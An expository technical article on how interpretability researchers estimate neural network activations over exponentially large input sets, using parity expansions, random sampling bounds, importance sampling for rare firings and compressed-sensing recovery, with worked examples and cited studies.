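# Estimating neural network activations over combinatorial input sets by sampling and sparse recovery

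## Why activations cannot be checked on every combination of inputs

A neural network computes many intermediate numbers as it turns an input into an output. Each neuron, the network's smallest unit, takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and applies a fixed non-linear function to it. The result is the neuron's activation. Language models also contain attention heads, which carry information from one position in a text to another. A language model's final output is a list of scores called logits, one for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Interpretability is the study of what these numbers depend on and how the network computes them.

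Researchers can study a neuron as a function by recording its activation on one input after another. Each measurement is called a probe, which is a single forward pass on one chosen or randomly drawn input, from which the researcher reads off the quantity of interest. (Interpretability researchers also use "probe" for a linear probe, a small linear classifier trained on activations.) The target function maps each input to the quantity being measured, which can be a neuron's activation, the output of an attention head, a logit or a score on some task.

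A combinatorial input set contains every input that results from making several independent choices, such as whether to keep or mask each word of a sentence. Its size is the product of the number of options for each choice, so each added on/off choice doubles it. Two families of methods aim to test far fewer inputs than the set contains. Random sampling estimates averages of the target function. Sparse recovery assumes that only a few terms matter when the function is written in a suitable form, and looks for those terms.

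Neither family examines the network's weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for transformers (the architecture behind most language models), distinguishes the analysis of internal mechanisms from behavioural evaluation, which studies outputs, and from input attribution, which studies the role of the inputs. Probing a neuron over many inputs falls somewhere between these categories. It measures an internal quantity but describes only what the neuron computes, and two quite different mechanisms could produce the same description. According to the survey, non-mechanistic methods can still help with mechanistic analysis.

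### How large the input sets are

The number of possible inputs varies greatly between tasks. Small networks that learn addition modulo 113 receive a pair of integers, each from 0 to 112, so there are 113² = 12,769 possible inputs. Keeping or masking each word in a text of *n* words gives 2ⁿ possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, possible sequences of ten tokens.

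At 1,000 forward passes a second, checking every input to the modular addition network takes 13 seconds. Checking every combination of masked and unmasked words takes about 17 minutes for 20 words and about 35 years for 40 words. For 100 words, there are 1.3 × 10³⁰ combinations, and checking them all would take about 4 × 10¹⁹ years, a few billion times the age of the universe. A machine a thousand times as fast could handle only ten more on/off choices in the same time.

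Checking every input can become infeasible even for networks far smaller than any commercial model. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four integers between 0 and 63. They wanted to prove a lower bound on each model's accuracy, and the most obvious way was to run the model on all 64⁴ sequences, about 16.8 million. This took roughly 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations per model. They chose four integers because that was the longest sequence for which the brute-force proof was feasible. A fifth integer would have multiplied the number of sequences by 64.

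They then used what they knew about the network to certify a lower accuracy with much less work. They proved that, for this architecture, if the model is right on certain sequences with at most three distinct integers, it is also right on the related sequences with four. Checking only the simpler sequences, and assuming the worst about the order of the integers, took about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer than full enumeration. The certified accuracy fell from 99.92% to 95.31%. Shorter proofs, which relied more on the team's understanding of the weights, certified about 70% at best. Knowledge of a network's structure can therefore replace enumeration, but here that knowledge came from reverse engineering a very simple model, and the approximations lowered the accuracy that could be certified.

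Without knowing how a neuron's activations on different combinations are related, a researcher has to measure them all. Suppose the researcher has tested every combination but one and the neuron was silent each time. The last combination could still give any activation, because nothing ties its value to the others. Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024) make this point about masked inputs in *Learning to Understand*. For an arbitrary function, no method does better than measuring all 2ⁿ combinations, which for a prompt of 8,000 words means 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ runs. O'Donnell (2021), in a textbook on the analysis of Boolean functions, similarly notes that being certain a function is linear requires checking every input, although a few random inputs are enough if "approximately linear" will do.

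If a neuron responds to exactly one of the 2⁴⁰ ways to mask 40 words, the chance that 5,000 random probes include that combination is about 1 in 220 million. The researcher would almost certainly see no response and conclude that the neuron does nothing, which is true for every input except one.

### Activations as weighted sums

Mathematicians describe the structure of a function on combinations by writing it as a weighted sum of simpler functions. A basis is a fixed family of simple functions that can be combined this way to give any target function, and a coefficient is the weight of one basis function in the sum. Researchers can choose which basis to use, and the most common one for on/off choices is the parity basis, or Walsh basis.

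Code each choice as a variable $x_i$ that equals +1 or −1, say +1 for a word that stays and −1 for a word that the researcher masks. For every subset $S$ of the variables there is one parity function, the product of the variables in it:

$$\chi_S(x) = \prod_{i \in S} x_i.$$

It equals +1 when an even number of the variables in $S$ are −1, and −1 when an odd number are. The empty subset gives the constant 1. As O'Donnell shows, every real-valued function of $n$ such variables has exactly one expansion

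$$f(x) = \sum_{S} \hat f(S)\, \chi_S(x), \qquad \hat f(S) = \frac{1}{2^n} \sum_{x} f(x)\, \chi_S(x).$$

The coefficient $\hat f(S)$ is the mean, over all inputs, of the target function multiplied by the parity function $\chi_S$. This formula works because the product of two different parity functions averages to zero. The product is itself a parity function, on the variables in exactly one of the two subsets, and any parity function other than the constant is +1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half. Multiplying the whole expansion by $\chi_S$ and averaging therefore eliminates every term except $\hat f(S)$.

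Each coefficient is an average over all 2ⁿ inputs, so computing even one exactly requires evaluating every input. However, a random sample of inputs can estimate the average.

Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025) point out in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* that anything a network computes can be treated as a function of on/off (±1) variables, because computers store every number as a string of bits. This encoding increases the number of variables. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes 16 bits, so ten tokens take 160. Individual bits may also have no meaning on their own, so a function with a short description in words may have a very long one in bits.

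The degree of a basis function is the number of variables in it. The degree-zero coefficient is the mean of the target function, and the degree-one coefficients describe the effect of each variable averaged over all settings of the others. An interaction is a basis function of two or more variables with a non-negligible coefficient. Zhang and colleagues measure how non-linear a function is by its degree, which is the largest degree of any basis function with a non-zero coefficient.

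Interactions need not build up in steps. O'Donnell gives the example of a majority vote among three variables, which equals

$$\tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2 + \tfrac12 x_3 - \tfrac12 x_1 x_2 x_3.$$

There is a three-way interaction here but no two-way interaction. A researcher who tested all the pairs first, and then tested only triples containing a pair that interacted, would miss it.

The number of candidates grows just as fast as the number of inputs, since every subset of the variables has its own parity function:

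| Variables | Pairs | Triples | All subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 1,048,576 |
| 40 | 780 | 9,880 | about 1.1 × 10¹² |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 166,167,000 | about 10³⁰¹ |

Rewriting the function as a weighted sum replaces 2ⁿ unknown activations with 2ⁿ unknown coefficients, so the number of unknowns stays the same. Limiting the degree leaves far fewer coefficients, but a text of 1,000 words still has 166 million candidate triples, far too many to test one at a time.

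What the expansion does provide is a way to measure how much each term matters. This is Parseval's identity:

$$\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_x f(x)^2 = \sum_S \hat f(S)^2.$$

The mean square of the target function equals the sum of its squared coefficients, and its variance equals the same sum without the constant term. So when a researcher keeps only a few terms as a surrogate (a short weighted sum that stands in for the target function), the mean squared error equals the sum of the squares of the dropped coefficients.

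Parseval's identity also limits how many large coefficients there can be. If the target function stays between −1 and +1, its squared coefficients add up to at most 1, so at most 100 of them can have an absolute value of 0.1 or more, regardless of the number of variables. This is only somewhat encouraging, because a function can still have no large coefficients and spread its variance over billions of tiny ones.

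### A neuron that computes AND

A two-input neuron is small enough to work through by hand. ReLU, a common non-linear function in neural networks, leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative numbers with zero. Consider a neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) on inputs of ±1:

| x₁ | x₂ | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
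| −1 | −1 | −3 | 0 |

The activation is 1 when both inputs are +1 and 0 otherwise, which is the logical operation AND. There are four parity functions on two variables: 1, x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂. To get each coefficient, multiply the last column by the parity function and average over the four rows. Only the first row contributes, and there all four parity functions equal 1, so every coefficient is 1/4:

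$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1) = \tfrac14 + \tfrac14 x_1 + \tfrac14 x_2 + \tfrac14 x_1 x_2.$$

Multiplying out (1 + x₁)/2 · (1 + x₂)/2 gives the same result, since this product equals 1 when both variables are +1 and 0 in the other three cases. O'Donnell uses products of this form, one for each input, to prove that every function has a parity expansion.

Parseval's identity holds here. The squared activation is 1 on one input in four, so its mean is 1/4, and the four squared coefficients are 1/16 each, which also sum to 1/4. The variance is 3/16. The two single variables contribute 2/16 and their interaction contributes 1/16, so a surrogate that ignores the interaction accounts for two thirds of the variance. Its values for the four rows of the table are 3/4, 1/4, 1/4 and −1/4. Each is off by 1/4, and the last is negative, which a ReLU neuron cannot output.

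In the parity basis, this neuron is as far from sparse as a two-variable function can be, because all four basis functions have nonzero coefficients of equal magnitude. In the AND basis, also known as the Möbius basis, it is a single basis function with coefficient 1. This basis codes each choice as 0 or 1 and consists of products of these variables, each of which equals 1 only when all its variables are 1. Parseval's identity does not hold in the AND basis, since the squared coefficient is 1 while the mean square of the activation is still 1/4. For integers modulo *p*, a natural choice is the cyclic Fourier basis, made up of sines and cosines that repeat every *p* steps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, uses Fourier coordinates of this kind for modular arithmetic.

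The same neuron has four nonzero coefficients in the parity basis and one in the AND basis. A neuron is therefore sparse only relative to a particular basis, and a researcher using a method that relies on sparsity needs a good guess at the basis before taking the first measurement.

### Two meanings of "sparse"

The word has a second use in interpretability that is easy to confuse with the first, because both involve writing something as a sum of a few terms.

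For Boolean functions, sparsity is a property of one function over all of its inputs. *A composition theorem for parity kill number* (2013) defines a function's Fourier sparsity as the number of its non-zero parity coefficients. In real networks few coefficients are exactly zero, so in practice a function counts as sparse in a stated basis if all but a few of its coefficients are close to zero.

Work on sparse autoencoders concerns a single input and many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that re-describes an activation vector, the list of all the activations at one place in a network. *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer* (2026) gives the standard set-up. An encoder turns the vector $h$ into a longer list of numbers $z_1, \dots, z_F$, most of them zero for any given input, and a decoder rebuilds the vector as

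$$\hat h = \sum_{f=1}^{F} z_f\, w_f + b,$$

where each $w_f$ is a fixed direction in activation space, $z_f$ is the strength of that feature and $b$ is a constant offset. The directions together form a dictionary, which training fits to the data. "Sparse" here means that few features are active on one input. It says nothing about how any one feature depends on combinations of input choices.

A feature can even have one of the two properties and lack the other. A feature that is active only when 20 on/off choices are all on is active on about one combination in a million, so it hardly ever appears in the sum for $\hat h$, which is what a sparse autoencoder is trained to achieve. But as a function of the 20 choices, it has 1,048,576 equal, non-zero parity coefficients. A feature that is active whenever an even number of the 20 choices are off has only two non-zero parity coefficients, but it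 is active on half of all combinations, which is a lot for a sparse autoencoder feature.

### What one would have to assume

Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, base their methods on the first of these meanings. They remove parts of a prompt, or internal components such as attention heads, and measure how the output changes. Each removal requires a run of the model, and the number of possible interactions grows exponentially with the number of parts. To avoid testing them all, they rely on two claims about how models behave, that relatively few interactions drive the output and that each of these involves only a few parts.

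Kang and colleagues found some direct evidence for this on inputs small enough to enumerate. They computed every AND coefficient for three prediction tasks with about 20 input features each, two of which used BERT, an older language model. A few thousand of the roughly one million coefficients were enough to reproduce the outputs almost exactly. I doubt this is a coincidence, but nobody can run the same check on 100 words.

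The choice of inputs is also an assumption. The coefficient formula and Parseval's identity give all 2ⁿ combinations equal weight, but a network in ordinary use meets only a tiny fraction of them. In *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy*, Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2025) treat a layer's on/off activation patterns as the input set, where any subset of neurons might jointly carry a feature. They argue that uniformly random patterns reveal almost nothing about the network's normal operation. They therefore set the target function to zero on every pattern that does not occur in the data, but this can create apparent interactions that are by-products of the choice of inputs. In one of their examples, only 4 of the 32 patterns of five neurons occur, and on those four the output equals the state of the third neuron. Yet the coefficient for all five neurons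 together is as large as the coefficient for the third neuron alone, because the two parity functions coincide on those four patterns.

For most models, it is realistic to run a few thousand probes but not all 2ⁿ. Estimating the activations on every combination from those few thousand requires assumptions about the basis, the number of large coefficients, their degree, and which inputs matter.

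## What random probes can estimate

Random sampling doesn't require the target function to be sparse. If the function's values lie between −1 and +1, a few thousand random probes give a good estimate of its mean, whether the text has 20 words or 2,000. Similarly, the sample size an opinion poll needs hardly depends on the size of the population. Sampling is less reliable for determining whether a neuron ever fires or which of several million possible interactions matter.

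### Means and coefficients named in advance

The calculation uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the probability that a sum of independent random numbers is far from its expected value. For $m$ independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the probability that their sum exceeds its expected value by $t$ or more is at most $\exp(-2t^2/m)$ (Ye, 2026, *Nearly Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Fourier-Sparse Boolean Functions*).

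Draw $m$ inputs independently and uniformly, run the network on each, and rescale each reading to $(1 + f(x))/2$, which lies between 0 and 1. If the sample mean of $f$ is too high by ε, the sum of the rescaled readings is too high by $m\varepsilon/2$. Substituting this for $t$ gives a probability of at most $\exp(-m\varepsilon^2/2)$. The same bound holds for a sample mean that is too low, so

$$\Pr\big(|\text{sample mean} - \text{true mean}| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2\exp(-m\varepsilon^2/2).$$

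To keep the chance of failure below δ, it is enough to take

$$m = \frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01 this comes to 4,239 probes, regardless of the number of variables $n$. Reducing the chance of failure from 1% to one in a million less than triples the number of probes, while halving the error tolerance ε quadruples it.

The number of probes needed also depends on the range of the target function. The ReLU function sets no upper limit on activations, so the researcher has to know or assume one. If a neuron's activations run from 0 to 20, estimating their mean to within 0.5 takes 4,239 probes, and estimating it to within 0.05 takes about 424,000.

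Each parity coefficient is also a mean, that of $f(x)\chi_S(x)$, and multiplying by $\chi_S(x)$ keeps the values between −1 and +1. So 4,239 probes are enough to estimate any one coefficient that the researcher names in advance, whether its degree is 1 or 50. The researcher can estimate a second coefficient without new forward passes by multiplying the same readings by a different parity function.

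Naming the coefficient in advance is essential. A researcher who computes thousands of estimates and reports the largest is likely to pick one that chance has inflated. The usual remedy is to divide the allowed chance of failure among all the coefficients under consideration, which puts their number inside the logarithm. With 100 variables there are 5,051 coefficients of degree at most 2 (one constant, 100 single variables and 4,950 pairs). Estimating all of them to within 0.05, with a 1% chance that even one estimate misses, takes about 11,100 probes. The same calculation for longer lists gives:

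| Coefficients to estimate, for 100 variables | How many | Sufficient probes |
|---|---|---|
| One, named in advance | 1 | 4,239 |
| All of degree at most 2 | 5,051 | about 11,100 |
| All of degree at most 5 | about 79 million | about 18,800 |
| All | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | about 59,700 |

As the last row shows, fewer than 60,000 probes contain enough information to estimate all 2¹⁰⁰ coefficients to within 0.05. But computing every estimate would take too long, because it would require about 10³⁰ averages.

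One forward pass also gives the activation of every neuron, so a researcher could use the same roughly 18,400 probes for all of them. For 10,000 neurons with 5,051 low-degree coefficients each, those probes would yield estimates of about 50 million coefficients.

A surrogate built from accurate coefficient estimates can still be inaccurate, because the errors add up. If the target function only takes the values ±1, each coefficient estimated from $m$ probes has a sampling variance of up to $1/m$. By Parseval's identity, a surrogate that used all 5,051 estimates from 11,100 probes would have a mean squared error of about 0.46 from sampling alone, while the variance of the target is at most 1. Most of that error comes from thousands of coefficients whose true values may be close to zero, and dropping every estimate below 0.1 in absolute value removes most of them. If all the estimates are within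 0.05 of the truth, this rule keeps every coefficient whose true absolute value is at least 0.15, and it keeps at most 400 coefficients in total. The resulting surrogate is good only if the dropped coefficients contribute little, meaning that the target is approximately sparse.

Random probes can measure a surrogate's average accuracy, whatever method produced it and whether or not that method's assumptions hold. The mean squared error is the mean of a function on the input set. If the surrogate, like the activation, stays between −1 and +1, this function's values are between 0 and 4. That range is twice as wide as the activation's, so estimating the mean squared error to within 0.05 takes four times as many fresh probes, about 17,000.

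### Units that almost never fire

An estimate with a small average error can still fail completely on rare inputs, as with the neuron that responds to only one way of masking 40 words. A thirty-variable version computes ReLU(x₁ + … + x₃₀ − 29) on inputs of ±1 and fires on one input in 2³⁰, or about one in a billion. The sample mean from 4,239 probes will almost certainly be exactly 0. This is within a billionth of the true mean, well inside the error Hoeffding's inequality allows, but it wrongly suggests that the neuron never fires.

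Estimating its parity coefficients is no help, because each of them is only 2⁻³⁰, far below anything that sampling could distinguish from zero.

If a neuron never fires in $m$ random probes, a researcher can say with 95% confidence that it fires on less than about $3/m$ of inputs. This is because a neuron that fires on a fraction $p$ of inputs has a $(1-p)^m \approx e^{-pm}$ chance of never firing in $m$ probes, which falls to 5% when $pm = \ln 20 \approx 3$. For 4,239 probes, the limit is about 1 in 1,400. Lowering it to one in a billion would take three billion probes without a firing, or about 35 days at 1,000 forward passes a second.

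The alternative is to draw inputs non-uniformly, with more of them from places where the neuron is likely to fire, and then correct for the distortion. This is importance sampling. If $p(x)$ is the original probability of an input and $q(x)$ is the probability under the new scheme, then

$$\sum_x p(x)\,h(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,h(x).$$

The mean of $h(x)$ under the original distribution $p$ equals the mean of $h(x)p(x)/q(x)$ under the new distribution $q$, as long as $q(x)$ is positive wherever $p(x)h(x)$ is non-zero.

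Suppose the researcher suspects that the thirty-variable neuron needs its inputs to be +1, and draws each variable as +1 with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5. If the guess is right, the neuron fires on 4.2% of the probes. A sample of 4,239 probes then produces about 180 firings, each with a weight of 2.2 × 10⁻⁸, and the estimate of the one-in-a-billion rate has a standard error of about 7%. But if fifteen of the thirty variables had to be −1, firings would be more than four million times rarer under this scheme than under uniform sampling. The researcher would again see only zeros, with no sign that the guess was wrong.

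### Where the better guesses come from

*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) takes its guess from a second, cheaper model. The paper measures how well a short description such as "lizard" matches a neuron in an image classifier by correlating the neuron's activation with the presence of the described concept across 50,000 images. The activations are easy to compute for every image, but the labels come from paid workers, and labelling every image three times would cost about $600 for one neuron and one description.

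Labelling a uniform sample takes less work but is often useless, because most concepts are rare. A single class in this dataset covers 50 images, so a uniform sample of 90 images misses all of them about 91% of the time. In theory, the best sampling scheme draws each image with probability proportional to $|h(x)|p(x)$, where $h(x)$ is the image's contribution to the correlation. Computing $h$ requires the labels, so Oikarinen and colleagues replaced them with predictions from SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. They also added a small constant so that every image could be selected.

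This scheme needed about 30 times fewer labels than uniform sampling to reach the same accuracy, both in a simulation with known labels and in a test with real workers on five neurons. Choosing images by the neuron's activation alone also improved greatly on uniform sampling, though less than using SigLIP did. In the full study, Oikarinen and colleagues collected labels on 90 images for each of 1,000 neuron-description pairs, for $720 in total.

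The study needed fewer labels but no fewer forward passes, since the network had already run on every image. Reducing forward passes on a combinatorial input set requires a way to predict activations with less compute than running the network. The 30-fold reduction is also far too small for a one-in-a-billion event.

Another approach is to probe every input in a small part of the set. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Input to Output* to find what activates the features of sparse autoencoders trained on Gemma-2-2B, a language model with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. Researchers usually look for this by running the model over a large body of text and collecting the passages where a feature is most active. The public collection that Liu and colleagues used for comparison came from 36,864 passages of 128 tokens each, or 4.72 million token positions.

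In short-context probing, each initial probe is a beginning-of-text marker followed by a single token. Excluding six special tokens leaves 255,994 probes, or about 0.51 million token positions, and one scan covers all features. When the scan is uninformative, an agent built on a language model can put words around the token and scan again. In a test on 100 features, only five needed follow-up scans. With the follow-up positions averaged over all 100 features, the total for a single feature is 0.59 million positions, 87% less than the pass over the text collection. The advantage disappears for large batches because each follow-up scan serves only one feature, while the pass over the text serves all of them. For all 100 features, short-context probing used 86% more positions than that pass.

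Descriptions from short-context probing were slightly worse than those that began from text passages, scoring 88.5% compared with 91.4% after refinement. Liu and colleagues scored each description on whether the feature was active on new prompts that fit the description and inactive on near misses.

Scanning the full vocabulary found activating tokens that the example passages lacked. One feature had 45 example passages, mostly showing the English word "the", and none contained any of the 22 tokens that activated the feature in the scan. Those tokens included *nel* and *nella*, Italian for "in the", and related forms in other languages.

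Another feature shows the limit of testing one token at a time. It was silent on all 255,994 tokens. When the agent put the word "Despite" before each token, the feature fired on four tokens in a random sample of 50,000 and on 39 in the full scan, including "soundness" and "flawless". If "Despite" is the only first word that works, the feature fires on about one in 1.7 billion pairs of tokens, less often than the thirty-variable neuron. Uniform sampling of pairs would have missed it, and a full scan of pairs would have taken 65 billion probes. The agent found it by guessing one word of context, but the method does not guarantee such a guess for features that depend on three or four words.

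### Estimating the rate of a rare output

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied the numerical version of this problem. They asked how often a small language model gives one particular token the highest logit when the input text is drawn from a fixed distribution with independent tokens. They were motivated by worst-case behaviour, since a harmful output that almost never occurs on one distribution can become common on another.

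The experiments used transformers with one, two and four layers and eight input distributions. Reference probabilities came from 2³² random samples, about 4.3 billion, and the target tokens had probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method was then limited to 2¹⁶ = 65,536 model calls. With that many calls, uniform sampling has about an even chance of never seeing even the most common of these tokens, and for the rarest it would return zero in all but about one attempt in 15,000. The reference probabilities for the rarest tokens are also imprecise, because an event of probability 10⁻⁹ occurs only about four times in 2³² samples, so its measured rate can easily be wrong by half.

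Two of their methods are forms of importance sampling. One uses gradients of the target logit to make tokens more likely at positions where they seem to raise it. The other takes a random walk through input texts, replacing one token at a time and favouring texts with a higher target logit. Both rely on the logit varying smoothly even when the event is all or nothing. Similarly, the thirty-variable neuron's activation is 0 for almost every input, but the sum inside the ReLU rises with every variable that switches to +1. A researcher who reads that sum can therefore move step by step towards the one input that makes the neuron fire.

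A third method, quadratic logit decomposition, collects activation vectors from random inputs instead of searching for particular inputs. It splits each vector into a part along the direction that favours the target token and a remainder. It then combines every first part with every remainder, which turns 65,536 vectors into 2³² artificial ones. These combinations are only valid if the two parts are independent, but the method's preparatory rescaling only makes them uncorrelated.

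Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling did better than extrapolating from activations, and that both did better than uniform sampling. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, dispute how much this comparison proves. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no triggering input and returned exactly zero, and the error measure that Wu and Hilton used is infinite for an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted formula before scoring them, but fitting it required the true probabilities, which would make an estimate unnecessary. I find this objection convincing, because the adjustment can improve a method's score in the cases where the method failed.

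Parulekar and Liu's method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. It starts with a population of activation vectors, discards those with the lowest scores for the target token, copies the rest, and moves the copies at random without letting their scores fall below the current threshold. It then raises the threshold and repeats. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept in each round. If each round keeps half the vectors, thirty rounds can reach a probability of 2⁻³⁰.

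The method's random moves follow a distribution of activation vectors fitted to data, so its estimates are only as good as the fit. When over- and underestimates counted about equally, the method beat quadratic logit decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, quadratic logit decomposition could do better because it tends to overestimate, so someone auditing a model for catastrophic outputs might prefer it. Both methods estimate how often a model produces a rare token, but neither returns an input text that produces it.

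### Solving for a sparse set of coefficients

The estimates so far do not require the target function to be sparse. If it is sparse, we can recover the whole function from fewer random probes than there are candidate coefficients.

Each probe gives one linear equation. Suppose the researcher has a list of $N$ candidate basis functions, such as all parity functions of degree at most 5. The reading on input $x^{(j)}$ is

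$$f(x^{(j)}) = \sum_{S} c_S\, \chi_S(x^{(j)}),$$

where the values $\chi_S(x^{(j)})$ are known and the coefficients $c_S$ are not. In matrix form this is $Ac = b$, with one row for each probe and one column for each candidate. If there are fewer probes than candidates, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the readings perfectly. Compressed sensing, which began as a technique for reconstructing signals from few measurements, selects the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values:

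$$\min_c \sum_S |c_S| \quad \text{subject to} \quad Ac = b.$$

Standard linear programming can solve the ℓ1 minimisation problem, whereas searching directly for the solution with the fewest non-zero coefficients would mean trying an enormous number of combinations.

Two variables are enough to see it work. Let the target function be x₁x₂, and suppose the researcher has probed three of the four inputs, (+1, +1), (+1, −1) and (−1, +1), with readings of 1, −1 and −1. Every expansion that fits these readings has the form

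$$t - t\,x_1 - t\,x_2 + (1+t)\,x_1x_2$$

for some number $t$, and predicts $1 + 4t$ on the input (−1, −1). The sum of absolute values is $3|t| + |1+t|$, which is smallest at $t = 0$. So ℓ1 minimisation finds x₁x₂ and correctly predicts a reading of 1 on the input that the researcher never tried. Minimising the sum of squares instead would give $t = -1/4$ and a prediction of 0.

If the target is instead the two-input AND neuron from the previous section, the readings on the same three inputs are 1, 0 and 0. The smallest possible sum of absolute values is now 1, but many expansions achieve it, with predictions for the last input anywhere from −1 to +1. In the AND basis, the same procedure has a single solution, the product of the two 0/1 variables, which correctly predicts 0. The results differ because the function is sparse enough for three probes only in the AND basis.

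To allow for many small coefficients, researchers usually accept some error in the fit. The lasso minimises

$$\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big(f(x^{(j)}) - \sum_S c_S\,\chi_S(x^{(j)})\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_S |c_S|.$$

A larger λ sets more coefficients to zero. It also shrinks the remaining ones, so a common last step is to refit those by ordinary least squares. Researchers can use the same procedure when they switch attention heads on or off instead of words.

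### How many probes sparse recovery needs

Candes and Tao (2004), in *Near Optimal Signal Recovery From Random Projections*, showed that a linear program can reconstruct a sparse or nearly sparse object from a small number of random measurements. For a function with $s$ non-zero coefficients among $N$ candidates, the number of measurements is on the order of $s \log N$, which grows slowly as candidates are added. With 50 non-zero coefficients and the 79 million parity functions of degree at most 5 in 100 variables, $s \ln N$ is about 900. With no limit on the degree, all 2¹⁰⁰ parity functions are candidates, and $s \ln N$ is about 3,500. The theorems multiply these figures by an unspecified constant, so the figures show how the number of measurements grows but don't give the number required.

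Estimating a coefficient by averaging $f(x)\chi_S(x)$ takes more probes than sparse recovery because all the other coefficients add random fluctuations to the average, even if every reading is exact. Sparse recovery solves for the large coefficients together, so they don't add noise to each other's estimates.

The $s \log N$ guarantee depends on the basis functions being spread out over the inputs. In *Sparsity and Incoherence in Compressive Sampling*, Candès and Romberg (2006) gave the number of samples as a constant times $\mu^2 s \log N$, where μ is the largest entry of the measurement matrix after rescaling. Parity functions equal +1 or −1 on every input, so μ has its smallest possible value, 1, and every probe carries some information about every coefficient. If each basis function is instead non-zero on a single input, $\mu^2$ equals the number of inputs, and the formula requires at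 least as many samples as there are inputs.

*Weighted eigenfunction estimates with applications to compressed sensing* (2011) gives a similar condition for other families of functions. If the basis functions are orthogonal and scaled to a mean square of 1, the bound grows with the square of the largest value that any of them takes.

Uniform probes are poor at estimating AND functions. An AND of ten variables equals 1 on only one input in 1,024, so it will equal 1 on about two of 2,000 probes. For an AND of thirty variables, the column of the matrix will almost certainly contain only zeros, so no algorithm can determine its coefficient, even though the function is a single term in the AND basis and therefore as sparse as a function can be. A researcher who expects AND-like behaviour can get better estimates by leaving most variables on in each probe, which is another use of importance sampling.

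Candès and Plan (2010), in *A Probabilistic and RIPless Theory of Compressed Sensing*, extended the guarantee to noisy measurements and approximately sparse functions, with results that cover the lasso. The guarantee requires independent random measurements with no overly large entries. It also requires isotropy, which here means that the basis functions are uncorrelated under the distribution that generates the probes. Parity functions satisfy isotropy when every variable is +1 or −1 with equal probability. They generally don't if the researcher masks only 10% of the words or takes inputs from ordinary text, and the guarantee then doesn't apply without a change of basis.

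This result concerns one fixed target function. To cover a fixed, finite collection of neurons, even thousands that share the same forward passes, a researcher can divide the allowed chance of failure among them, as with the coefficients above. Other theorems guarantee that a single set of probes works for every sparse function at once, but their bounds contain extra logarithmic factors. *A data-driven framework for sparsity-enhanced surrogates with arbitrary mutually dependent randomness* (2018) gives a bound on the order of $s \log^3 s \log N$, and for $s = 50$ the additional factor is about 60.

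For functions that only take the values ±1, Ye combines earlier results to show that on the order of $nk$ uniform random probes are both necessary and sufficient to identify any function with at most $k$ non-zero parity coefficients of any degree. The factor of $n$ is needed even if the function is a single parity, because there are 2ⁿ possible parities and each reading of ±1 rules out at most half of those remaining, so it takes at least $n$ probes to single one out.

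### Noise and the worst input

Most of these guarantees concern either exact recovery or error averaged over all inputs. A surrogate with low average error can still have large errors on particular inputs, even when no single basis function is rare. Suppose the target function is x₁, and the surrogate's coefficients for 100 single variables are each too high by 0.01. The mean squared error is 100 × 0.01² = 0.01, so the surrogate has a faithfulness (R²) of 99%. But when all the variables are +1, the errors add up to 1. Someone who uses the surrogate to search for the input with the highest activation is likely to select such inputs.

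van Doornmalen, Molina and colleagues (2026), in *Tight L∞ Sample Complexity for Low-Degree and Sparse Boolean Polynomials*, asked how many probes it takes to keep the error below ε on every input simultaneously. For functions with at most $s$ non-zero parity coefficients, the answer is on the order of $ns^2$ if the readings are noisy and $ns$, up to logarithmic factors in $s$, if they are exact. With 100 variables and 10 coefficients, the difference is between 10,000 and 1,000, before constants and the dependence on ε.

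The factor $s^2$ follows almost directly from Hoeffding's inequality. Errors in $s$ coefficients can all add up on one input, so each coefficient has to be accurate to about $\varepsilon/s$, and the number of probes grows with the inverse square of that accuracy. Choosing among $2^n$ candidates contributes the factor $n$. Van Doornmalen and colleagues analyse the simple method of averaging $f(x)\chi_S(x)$ over uniform random probes and keeping the $s$ largest estimates. Their lower bound shows that no method improves on the order $ns^2$, even one that chooses each probe after seeing the earlier readings.

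The result requires the function to stay between −1 and +1, $s$ to be at most about $n$, and ε to be below a fixed constant. The noise must be independent from probe to probe, average to zero, rarely take extreme values, and have a typical size that is not close to zero.

If the researcher knows only that the degree is at most $d$, and not that the function is sparse, the corresponding numbers of probes are of order $n^{d+1}$ with noise and $n^d$ without. For average error, as van Doornmalen and colleagues point out, Eskenazis and Ivanisvili had already proved that a number of random probes proportional to $\log n$ is enough when the degree is fixed. A surrogate that is reliable on every input therefore needs far more probes than one that is reliable on most.

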